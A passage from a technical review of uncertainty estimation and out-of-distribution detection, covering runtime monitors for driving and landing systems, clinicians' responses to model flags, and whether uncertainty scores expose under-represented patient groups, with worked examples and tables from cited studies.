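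Setting the threshold was also laborious, because a radiologist had to grade 400 outlines to find the 52 failures it was based on. Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the network may mean repeating this work. The evaluation was retrospective, so no clinician received a flag during a patient's care.

### Monitors for black-box classifiers

Software in a car or an aircraft often has to respond to an OOD flag before a person can review it. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a system while it operates and can reject its output. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as only one part of runtime monitoring, which should also check the sensors, the flow of data and whether the model responds in time.

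*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest recent test of monitors for classifiers. Its monitor, SPROUT, does not need access to the classifier's internals. It computes several uncertainty measures, such as the entropy of the probabilities and the agreement with other classifiers trained on the same task. A second model predicts from these measures whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The researchers trained this second model on some datasets and tested it on others, so a developer could reuse it for a new task.

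SPROUT was tested on 31 tabular datasets, covering problems such as network attacks and failing hard disks, and on four image datasets. In the best case, a simple classifier of network traffic was wrong on 22.6% of records. SPROUT rejected the same share of its answers and left no errors. Part of this success is probably due to the other classifiers that SPROUT uses. They include gradient-boosted trees, usually a strong method for tabular data, so a developer might have done as well by using them in place of the simple classifier.

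Results on images varied more. For one network classifying photographs of food, SPROUT cut the share of inputs with an accepted wrong answer from 16.7% to 3.3%. On flowers and facial expressions, it removed only a small share of the errors. The most important measure by far was agreement with five other networks. Running those networks is partly why SPROUT made image classification take about five times as long, compared with four times for ordinary tabular classifiers.

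That delay could matter on a road. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 0.6 metres during a 20-millisecond classification and 3 metres during a 100-millisecond one. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a developer could leave out the slow measures, though the monitor would then catch somewhat fewer errors. They give traffic-sign recognition as a possible use, but none of their datasets contains driving or flight scenes. They also measured how well the monitor caught classification errors without testing OOD inputs separately.

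### Missed road users and runways

Most evidence from realistic driving and flight scenes comes from object detection, where a network has to find objects as well as classify them. The network's most dangerous error is to miss an object entirely, which leaves no prediction for a monitor to check for low confidence.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a network that detects road users with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor summarises the network's internal activity over several frames and predicts whether the network has missed any road users up to 50 metres ahead. They trained it on recorded drives with known errors and tested it on 6,019 frames from 150 other drives. The network had missed at least one road user in 918 of these frames, or 15%.

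The AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time. The table shows the resulting false alarms. I calculated the last column from the number of frames of each kind.

| Frames with a missed road user that the monitor catches | Other frames flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

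At the 80% setting, the monitor would flag more than half of all frames. The dataset has two labelled frames per second, so the monitor would raise about one flag every second, far too many for emergency braking. If it flagged frames at random, 15% of its flags would be correct. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers used the test frames to set the thresholds for each row.

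The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because crowded scenes contain both more road users to miss and more that the network detects with high confidence. A nearest-neighbour score reached 0.62. Yatbaz and colleagues describe their monitor as an extra signal that needs little computation, for use within a larger safety system, and say it should not raise alarms alone.

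In aviation, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports a similar test of three monitors on a network that finds the runway in synthetic images of a landing. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned range. The second, the OOD monitor, compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third checks values from inside the network and is a version of Outside-the-Box, which Guérin and colleagues had tested on classifiers.

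The network failed to locate the runway to a strict standard on about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 46 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 19.9% |
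| Values inside the network | 40 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 82 errors per 1,000 images instead of 97. The OOD monitor alone was hardly better than chance. It flagged unusual images, but the network was about as accurate on those as on the rest.

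The OOD monitor did better when the researchers corrupted the images. In heavy fog the network was wrong on 29% of images, and the monitor caught 96% of these errors. It did so by rejecting almost every image, including most of those in which the network found the runway correctly. With mild random noise it rejected 99.8% of images, although the network was right on 68% of them. The monitor caught only 16% of the errors with medium frosted blur, which the four image properties apparently captured poorly.

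The paper argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. That depends on how much the pilots need the system when the monitor rejects an image. Losing the system in fog may be harmless if they can land safely without it, but not if they rely on it most when they cannot see the runway. The paper concludes that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

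### Delay and repeated false alarms

A camera or lidar produces a stream of inputs, so a false-alarm rate that looks low for single images can still cause frequent interruptions. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of other road users, therefore uses two time-based measures. Detection delay is how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm after conditions change. Mean time to false alarm is how long it runs on average under normal conditions before raising one.

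Reducing a monitor's false alarms conflicts with raising real alarms quickly. Suppose a monitor in a car checks ten frames per second and wrongly flags 1% of normal frames. If the errors were independent, there would be a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring three flags in a row would extend this to about 28 hours, but it would also delay real alarms by two frames, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. In practice false alarms would fall much less, because successive frames look alike and a monitor that wrongly flags one is likely to flag the next.

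The monitor in *TRIM* avoids most of the computing delay. Its final step takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and summarising the network's activity takes less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card. The researchers also trained versions to predict errors in future frames. Their AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for a second and a half, about the same as for the current frame with the same inputs. These scores may reflect real warning signs, or they may arise because a pedestrian whom the network misses now is likely to be missed half a second later too.

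*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares OOD detectors for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to control something. For all but one of the nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate. Taking delay into account as well, the paper advises developers to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most before they select a detector.

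### How people respond to a flag

Wrong advice from a model can make clinicians' decisions worse. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed diseases of the larynx before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In 102 assessments, the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 24 of these the clinician switched to the model's answer.

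These figures give a rough idea of how good a flag would have to be. Suppose that clinicians ignore the model whenever a flag appears, and that the flag covers a share $s$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. The model was wrong in 264 assessments and right in 536, so the flag improves overall accuracy if

$$264 \times 0.087\, s > 536 \times 0.147\, f$$

This requires $s$ to be at least 3.4 times $f$. In the liver study, the best method's ratio was about 8 on internal scans and 4 on external ones. For the 20% referral rule in the retinopathy study, the ratio was only about 2. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. A flag that brings in a specialist could also help at a lower ratio than one that only prompts the same clinician to ignore the model.

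Clinicians may also fail to act on the uncertainty they see. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which five medical experts viewed blood cell images with a model's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance.

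That conclusion is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. Some of the wrong predictions came with low uncertainty, so the score would have misled an expert who trusted it. The experts also saw the score from the start, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with even more wrong predictions without it. A better test would randomly assign clinicians to see the same predictions with or without an uncertainty flag, and count both the correct predictions they rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.

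*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) cites a systematic review that found little research on whether uncertainty estimates benefit clinicians working with AI. In the paper's own experiment, researchers gave AI agents uncertainty estimates for chest X-rays. The estimates improved the agents' decisions, but the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers presented the estimates. Doctors might respond differently, since they have limited time and can grow tired of false alarms.

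None of these studies measured whether an OOD flag led to a better outcome for a patient, a driver or a pilot. The medical studies come closest, in particular those that count real errors a flag would have caught, such as the 18 liver failures and the 33 misidentified tumours. The driving and landing experiments used recorded or synthetic scenes, with nobody at the controls to respond to an alarm.

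## Whether uncertainty is higher for under-represented groups

The fairness claim is that uncertainty scores will be higher for groups with few training examples. Bhatt and colleagues argued for this using a hypothetical breast-cancer tool. A small calculation shows when the claim holds.

### The same small group in two models

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records. Group A supplies 9,900 of them, and 10% of its patients have the disease. Group B supplies 100, and 30% of its patients have it. When a model estimates a rate $p$ from $n$ records, the standard error of the estimate is

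$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that treats the groups separately estimates 10% for A with a standard error of 0.003, and 30% for B with a standard error of 0.046. B's standard error is 15 times as large, so the group is easy to identify, and collecting more records from it is the right response.

If 1,020 of 10,000 patients are sick, a model that ignores the groups estimates a 10.2% risk for everyone, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That estimate is about right for A but wrong by 20 percentage points for B, or about 65 standard errors, and the reported uncertainty does not reflect this error. More data in the same proportions would make the problem harder to see. With a million records, the standard error would fall to 0.03 percentage points, but the estimate for B would still be 10.2%.

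The choice of score matters even when the model separates the groups. The table gives two of the scores from the earlier sections, in nats.

| Model | Group | Estimated rate | Standard error | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | A | 10% | 0.003 | 0.325 | 0.00005 |
| Separate | B | 30% | 0.046 | 0.611 | 0.005 |
| Pooled | A and B | 10.2% | 0.003 | 0.329 | 0.00005 |

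Predictive entropy is higher for B mainly because 30% is closer to an even split than 10% is. If only 2% of group B had the disease, its entropy would be 0.098, and the smaller group would look like the better understood one. Mutual information does not have this problem. For small standard errors it is approximately

$$\mathcal{I} \approx \frac{\text{SE}^2}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

so it depends only on the number of records. But it is also tiny compared with the entropy, and a deep network only approximates it.

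Deep networks fall somewhere between the two models. If patients in the two groups have nearly the same features, as dogs and cats did in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the network pools them. But *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that the features of a chest X-ray network partly separated patients by sex, age and race, although nobody had trained the network to do this. Different disease rates are also realistic, since 18.3% of Black patients in the same dataset had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of white patients.

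Even if the features partly separate the groups, the last layer may not use that separation. Training several networks does not solve the problem either, because five networks that all pool the groups will all output 10.2%.

Scores based on feature distance can instead overstate uncertainty. If patients in group B look different in ways unrelated to the disease, their distance from the training data will be large even if the network diagnoses them accurately.

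### Mammograms by race and scanner

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, tested the claim on 108,230 mammograms from 33 clinical sites. They trained a network to reproduce radiologists' ratings of breast density, which had four categories from fatty to extremely dense. They ran 100 dropout passes on each test image and repeated the experiment with five random starts.

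The table gives the network's agreement with the radiologists as a kappa score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Softmax uncertainty is one minus the highest probability. Predictive variance measures how much the probabilities vary between dropout passes and is given in thousandths.

| Group | Share of data | Agreement | Softmax uncertainty | Predictive variance |
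|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 0.292 | 3.9 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 4.3 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 3.5 |
| Other race | 0.7% | 0.625 | 0.286 | 3.7 |
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.280 | 3.4 |
| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 | 0.304 | 3.7 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 | 0.272 | 3.2 |
| Other scanner | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.270 | 5.9 |

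Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty. Hispanic patients had the lowest agreement of any racial group, but their softmax uncertainty was no higher than that of white patients, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to look more closely at this group. The scanner results are worse, because the rarest scanners had both the lowest agreement and the lowest softmax uncertainty.

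Predictive variance did better. It was highest for the two groups with the lowest agreement, Hispanic patients among the racial groups and the rarest scanners among the scanner groups. It did not track group size, though, since Asian patients were less than 2% of the data but had the same variance as white patients. The ADS scanners had the lowest variance in the table even though their agreement was poor.

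Some of these differences may arise because breast density varies between racial groups. Variance was 5.0 for extremely dense breasts and 4.3 for fatty ones, the two rarest categories, and about 3.3 for the two common ones. A racial group with more breasts in the rare categories would have a higher average variance even if variance within each category were the same for every group. The comparison by race does not adjust for density.

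Lu and colleagues also measured the average gap in agreement between groups as they removed the most uncertain cases. As they increased the share removed from 1% to 25%, overall agreement rose from 0.646 to 0.682. When they ranked cases by softmax uncertainty, the gap between racial groups widened from 0.041 to 0.059 and the gap between scanners from 0.064 to 0.082. With predictive variance, the racial gap also widened, from 0.037 to 0.047, but the scanner gap shrank from 0.061 to 0.040. Two scores with similar overall results can therefore move the same gap in opposite directions.

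### Unfamiliar lesions on dark skin

The mammography study applied uncertainty scores to familiar kinds of image. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) asked whether OOD detectors work equally well on different skin tones. They trained a network on the ISIC images but left out two rare diagnoses, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, to serve as unknown diseases. To represent a change of equipment, they used a separate collection of pictures taken mostly with ordinary cameras and phones. They estimated skin tone from the colour of the healthy skin in each picture.

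They compared the softmax score, ODIN and four versions of their own method, subset scanning. Subset scanning searches a layer of the network for the group of units with the most unusual activity, and some versions first alter the image slightly. The table shows each detector's AUROC on dark skin minus its AUROC on light skin, in points.

| Detector | Dermatofibroma (10 dark-skin images) | Vascular lesions (9) | New equipment (326) |
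|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −6.1 | +4.9 | −2.6 |
| ODIN | +14.7 | +25.4 | −4.1 |
| Scanning, softmax layer | +9.0 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Scanning, softmax layer, altered image | +18.5 | +11.8 | −1.2 |
| Scanning, first layer, altered image | +18.5 | +29.6 | +4.1 |
| Scanning, all layers, altered image | +11.1 | +40.3 | +3.0 |

Detection was better on dark skin in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest this could be partly because the ISIC data contain so few images of dark skin, which would fit the fairness claim. However, 12 of the comparisons rest on only 9 or 10 images of dark skin. An AUROC of 0.75 measured on 10 unfamiliar images has a standard error of about 0.09, so differences of 10 or even 20 points could easily be due to chance. In the other six comparisons, which used 326 images of dark skin, detection was better on dark skin in three, and no difference was larger than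 about four points.

The largest difference in the table is also hard to interpret as good detection. The version that scans all the layers had an AUROC of 0.79 for vascular lesions on dark skin and 0.38 for those on light skin. An AUROC of 0.38 means that the detector usually scored the unknown disease as more familiar than the diseases in the training data. A detector that does this on light skin has probably not learned to recognise an unknown disease and may be responding to dark skin itself.

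Kim and colleagues split only the OOD images by skin tone, so their design cannot rule out that dark skin itself raises the uncertainty score. Suppose that the score is normally distributed, and that dark skin and an unknown disease each raise it by one standard deviation. If nearly all the familiar images show light skin, the AUROC for detecting unknown diseases would be 0.92 on dark skin and 0.76 on light skin. If the familiar images showed dark skin instead, the AUROC on dark skin would also be 0.76. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar lesions on light skin would flag 26% of those on dark skin.

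The study does not report how often the detectors flagged familiar lesions on dark skin, the figure most relevant to the fairness claim. A high rate would be evidence that the score reveals a gap in the training data. It would also mean that the clinic withheld more correct diagnoses from dark-skinned patients.

### When the larger group is more uncertain

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing groups by their average uncertainty as well as their error rates. They trained Bayesian neural networks on two datasets common in fairness research. Adult contains census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, used to predict whether they will reoffend. Epistemic uncertainty here is the variance between the sampled networks' predictions, given in ten-thousandths.

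| Dataset | Group | People | Epistemic uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black | 2,817 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Adult | White | 25,933 | 0.006 | 0.77 |
| Adult | Women | 9,872 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Adult | Men | 20,380 | 0.0006 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS | Black | 3,175 | 6 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | White | 2,103 | 4 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | Women | 1,175 | 3 | 0.77 |
| COMPAS | Men | 4,997 | 6 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | Under 25 | 1,347 | 10 | 0.64 |
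| COMPAS | Over 45 | 1,293 | 2 | 0.75 |

The Adult results fit the fairness claim, since the smaller groups have far higher epistemic uncertainty. In COMPAS, the larger groups have higher uncertainty instead. The two age groups are almost the same size, but the uncertainty for defendants under 25 is more than four times as high.

Kuzucu and colleagues interpret the COMPAS results as a sign of deeper problems in the data, including an imbalance between the two outcomes that more data could correct. Their own counts do not fit the imbalance explanation well, because outcomes are more balanced in the groups with higher uncertainty. About 52% of the Black defendants and 48% of the men reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants and 35% of the women.

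A simpler explanation is that networks' predictions vary more on cases that are hard to predict. The standard error of a proportion behaves the same way, since $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. In COMPAS, the groups with higher epistemic uncertainty also had higher aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and aleatoric uncertainty was 1.46 times as high. For young defendants compared with old, the ratios were 4.35 and 3.36. Abe and colleagues had found a similar pattern for images, where disagreement between networks mostly followed each network's own uncertainty.

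High uncertainty did not mean low accuracy either. In the Adult dataset, the network was more accurate for the smaller groups. Only 13% of the Black people in the data earned more than $50,000, so a rule that always predicted a low income would be right for 87% of them, slightly more often than the network was.

Kuzucu and colleagues show with artificial data that two groups can have equal uncertainty but different accuracy, or equal accuracy but different uncertainty. In one case, two equally large groups had the same epistemic uncertainty, but the network's accuracy was 0.74 for one and 0.93 for the other. In another, accuracy was 0.95 for both groups, but epistemic uncertainty was almost three times as high for one of them.

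D-Vlog, a real dataset of video blogs for detecting depression, gave a similar result. It includes 639 women and 322 men. A model that used both sound and images had the same average uncertainty for women and men, but its accuracy was 0.59 for women and 0.73 for men. A sound-only version showed 38% higher epistemic uncertainty for women. Kuzucu and colleagues blame the dataset creators' decision to cut every video at 596 seconds, which removed an average of 71 seconds from the videos of depressed women, the longest in the dataset. If they are right, adding more women would not help unless the creators also kept the full recordings. Training on uncut videos would test this explanation.

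### What counts as a small group

A simple count can misidentify the under-represented group. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) divided the ISIC patients by age. The table shows some of the classes in their training set.

| Diagnosis | Aged 60 or over | Under 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 1,638 | 8,280 |
| Melanoma | 1,835 | 1,161 |
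| Basal cell carcinoma | 1,895 | 585 |
| Actinic keratosis | 594 | 99 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 470 | 52 |
| All eight classes | 7,938 | 10,912 |

Patients under 60 have more images in total because so many of their images show moles, but they have fewer images for five of the eight diagnoses, including all three cancers. Mehta and colleagues tested the network on equal numbers of images of each diagnosis from both age groups. Its average accuracy across the diagnoses was lower for patients under 60, the group with more images overall, at 67% compared with 73% for older patients.

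Mehta and colleagues measured uncertainty with predictive entropy from three networks, using 20 dropout passes each. As they removed the most uncertain predictions, accuracy rose for both age groups and the gap between them narrowed. The networks made more mistakes on one group, but tended to be uncertain about those mistakes. This is some of the better evidence for the fairness claim, although entropy does not show whether a shortage of examples caused the uncertainty.

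They then balanced the data by discarding images until both age groups had 4,166, with equal numbers for each diagnosis. The initial gap shrank, but accuracy fell for both groups, and removing uncertain predictions now widened the gap. In a third network, trained to give more weight to whichever group had the higher loss, removing uncertain predictions narrowed the gap for melanoma and basal cell carcinoma but slightly widened it overall.

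Mehta and colleagues found similar trade-offs in two other tasks. In outlining brain tumours, the disadvantaged group was small tumours, which had 30 training scans compared with 168 for large ones. Small tumours are also harder to outline, so their lower scores could be due to this difficulty as much as to the shortage of training scans. In predicting the severity of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, removing uncertain predictions narrowed the gap between age groups on one cognitive test but not on another.

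Group averages can also hide differences within a group. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) treats skin colour as continuous and finds that accuracy mostly rises with the number of training images of a similar colour. People with unusual tones in a well-covered group therefore risk lower accuracy, which a score for each individual could in principle reveal.

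However, a small group's poor results do not always come from its size. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that F1 scores were lowest for patients under 40 in three collections of chest X-rays, and links this to the group's small share of the data. But F1 also tends to be lower when a disease is rare, and chest diseases are less common in younger patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* found significantly higher rates in older patients for all four chest conditions it studied.

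### Giving uncertain training examples more weight

A developer can also use uncertainty to improve a model for minority groups without identifying them. The method UMIX, from Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, starts by training a network in the usual way and recording its prediction for every training example after each pass through the data. The uncertainty of example $i$ is the share of the last $T$ passes in which the network got it wrong:

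$$u_i = \frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{T}, \qquad w_i = 1 + \eta\, u_i$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much the example counts when the developer trains a second network, and $\eta$ controls how much the first network's errors raise that weight. With $\eta = 5$, an example that the first network got wrong in 8 of 10 passes would count five times as much as one it always got right. UMIX also blends pairs of training examples to keep the second network from memorising the heavily weighted ones.

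Han and colleagues tested UMIX on online comments, photographs of celebrities' faces, and photographs of birds, few of which show waterbirds on land. The table gives the average accuracy and the lowest accuracy for any group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | UMIX, average | UMIX, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
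| Faces | 94.9% | 47.8% | 90.1% | 85.3% |
| Comments | 92.2% | 56.0% | 90.6% | 70.1% |

The gains for the worst group are large, and blending without the weights gave only 56.2% on the birds. Han and colleagues chose their settings using a validation set with group labels, but choosing them without those labels lowered worst-group accuracy by only about one point on the birds and the faces. They also found much higher average uncertainty for minority groups on both datasets.

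We can learn little about OOD scores from these results, because UMIX calculates its uncertainty from the correct label. That uncertainty is a record of past errors, so nobody can compute it for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown. UMIX also works best when the network misclassifies most of a minority group. In the hospital example, a pooled model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would misdiagnose 30% of group B and 10% of group A. B would have the higher average uncertainty, but 990 of the 1,020 examples with extra weight, or 97%, would belong to A.

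Han and colleagues assume that the training labels contain no noise, because they consider it usually intractable to tell noisy examples from minority ones. If a dataset contained wrong diagnoses, UMIX would give those examples extra weight too.

### Searching for hidden subgroups

Developers can look for the groups a classifier fails on without using uncertainty. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect an enlarged heart in 223,228 chest X-rays. They sorted the test images into 15 clusters, using the network's predictions together with features from a general-purpose model of images and text. They compared these clusters with 17 groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray.

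| Measure | Range across recorded groups | Range across discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| AUROC for the diagnosis | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

The clusters showed much larger gaps than the recorded groups did, partly because Bissoto and colleagues used the network's predictions to form them. The cluster with the lowest accuracy consists of images that the network nearly always labelled as positive. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts there and correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Such a cluster is not surprising given the method, but its low AUROC of 0.67 is more informative, because the network also did poorly at ranking patients with enlarged hearts above healthy ones.

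Most clusters reflected how the hospital took the image, such as the angle of view or the presence of tubes and pacemakers. Sex, race and other illnesses mattered less. Some differences had no explanation in the records. For example, the network detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one cluster but 15% in another with a similar profile. A radiologist would have to look at the images to find out why.

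In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted dermatology images into seven clusters by appearance. They also found that the clusters matched patients' sex and age only weakly. In a separate dataset, clusters barely matched skin type. The network's probabilities for the dermatology images were least accurate in clusters with many malignant lesions.

Masroor and colleagues then trained networks to perform well on every cluster instead of every demographic group. With the best training method, the average AUROC for the worst-off demographic group rose from 0.851 to 0.869. They also prove that if each demographic group consists of whole clusters, a group's loss can never exceed that of the worst cluster. But in their data every cluster contains both men and women, and both older and younger patients, so the measured improvement is better evidence than the proof.

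A third approach keeps the groups recognisable. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from the image and corrects these predictions using a small set of patients with complete records. Adding CAPRA to one existing training method raised worst-group accuracy from 67% to 79% on photographs of the retina, from 39% to 49% on skin lesions and from 70% to 72% on chest X-rays. Adding it to another method lowered worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 78% to 75%.

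The same paper explains that OOD detection can miss the problem because no score for a single image can measure a change in the proportions of patient groups. If a clinic starts to see more patients from a group that the network classifies badly, that change causes harm even though each new image may still look like the training data.

The methods also differ in the records they need.

| Method | Needs diagnoses? | Needs group records? | What it can find |
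|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by group | Yes | Yes | Known groups with many errors |
| Error rate by cluster | Yes | No | Similar-looking cases with many errors |
| CAPRA | Yes | For a small sample | Errors linked to age, sex or image quality |
| Average uncertainty by group | No | Yes | Known groups with high scores |
| Uncertainty of each case | No | No | Single cases with high scores |

Uncertainty is the only option in the table that needs no diagnoses, which is an advantage for very small groups. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 217,672 mammograms, of which 384 came from American Indian and Alaska Native patients and only 19 of those were positive. If the network detected 68% of the group's positive cases, as it did overall, an estimate of that rate from 19 mammograms would have a standard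 error of about 11 percentage points. An average uncertainty score could use all 384 mammograms. But the hospital would still need to know which patients belonged to the group, and the mammography results of Lu and colleagues suggest that whether the group's uncertainty was higher would depend on which score the hospital used.

When diagnoses arrive, even late, a hospital can monitor errors directly. Kundu and colleagues track the share of cancers detected in successive batches, add up the shortfalls from the usual level, and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. In simulations, this method quickly detected a decline when the share of an underperforming group changed.

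### Missing data, harder cases and noisy labels

Suppose that a score is higher for group B. Before the hospital pays for more data, it needs to rule out other causes.

Missing inputs can raise uncertainty on their own. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that its model's uncertainty was 42% higher for patients without imaging. Uncertainty also differed by 15% between types of facility, with rural patients higher, and by 0.5% between the sexes. The paper treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data represent the patient poorly. But if every urban patient had imaging and 36% of rural patients did not, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 15%. In that case, the rural patients without imaging would need scans, and adding more rural records without imaging to the training data would not make up for the missing scans.

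Harder cases can also raise a group's uncertainty. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applied conformal prediction to ISIC images and compared prediction set sizes. The sets contained the right diagnosis about equally often in every subgroup, but their size varied, with larger differences between lesion types and between body sites. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a demographic group with more lesions at body sites that are harder to classify could have higher uncertainty for that reason alone.

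Noisy labels are harder to recognise from the scores. Suppose that doctors record the wrong result for 10% of group B's patients, sick and healthy alike. The observed disease rate would be about 34% instead of 30%, with a standard error of 0.047, almost the same as before. Four times as many records would halve the standard error whether or not the labels were accurate. If they were noisy, however, the model would become more confident in 34% instead of approaching the true rate.

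The hospital can distinguish these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train again with group A cut to the size of group B | A's uncertainty and error rise towards B's level |
| Missing inputs | Remove the same inputs from A's records | A's uncertainty rises towards B's level |
| Harder cases | Ask several experts to diagnose cases from both groups independently | The experts disagree more about B |
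| Noisy labels | Check a random sample of labels against biopsies or a panel | More of B's labels are wrong |
| Groups wrongly pooled | Train again with group membership as an input | Predictions for B change and become more accurate |

The test for pooling matters most when the pooled model's uncertainty is low, because there is then no warning of a problem. The test requires records of group membership and enough diagnoses from group B to check whether the new predictions are better. In the hospital example, 100 records would be enough, since the gap between 10% and 30% is more than four times the standard error for group B. A gap of five points would be too small to detect with that many.

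Nodet and George's estimators could replace some of this retraining, but in their experiments the estimators identified noisy labels much more reliably than missing groups. Cutting group A to 100 records takes little computation by comparison, and the hospital can repeat it with different random samples to see how much the result varies. But A's smaller sample may not behave like B's. If A's patients resemble one another, 100 may be enough, while a more varied group B would need several hundred.

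## How abstention and flagging affect different groups

A group's uncertainty scores may be high for a harmless reason, but a threshold still sends more of its members to a doctor. Abstaining on the least confident cases can also make the answers that a group does receive less accurate.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without abstention | 855 of 900 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |
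| Correct answers removed | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers removed | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Correct with abstention | 795 of 810 (98.1%) | 40 of 65 (61.5%) | 835 of 875 (95.4%) |

With abstention, overall accuracy rises by three points, but group B's accuracy falls by more than eight. Abstention raises a group's accuracy only if the removed answers were less accurate than the group's average. In group A, 67% of the removed answers were correct, well below the group's average of 95%, while in group B, 86% were correct, well above its average of 70%.

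*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in real data, using five datasets on which networks tend to rely on shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the condition but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed yet.

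They formed groups by combining each label with the shortcut, such as effusion with no device visible, and followed the group with the lowest initial accuracy. In a task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell steadily as the classifier abstained more. For the X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a task about pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence. In the mammography study by Lu and colleagues, the gap between racial groups also widened with either uncertainty score.

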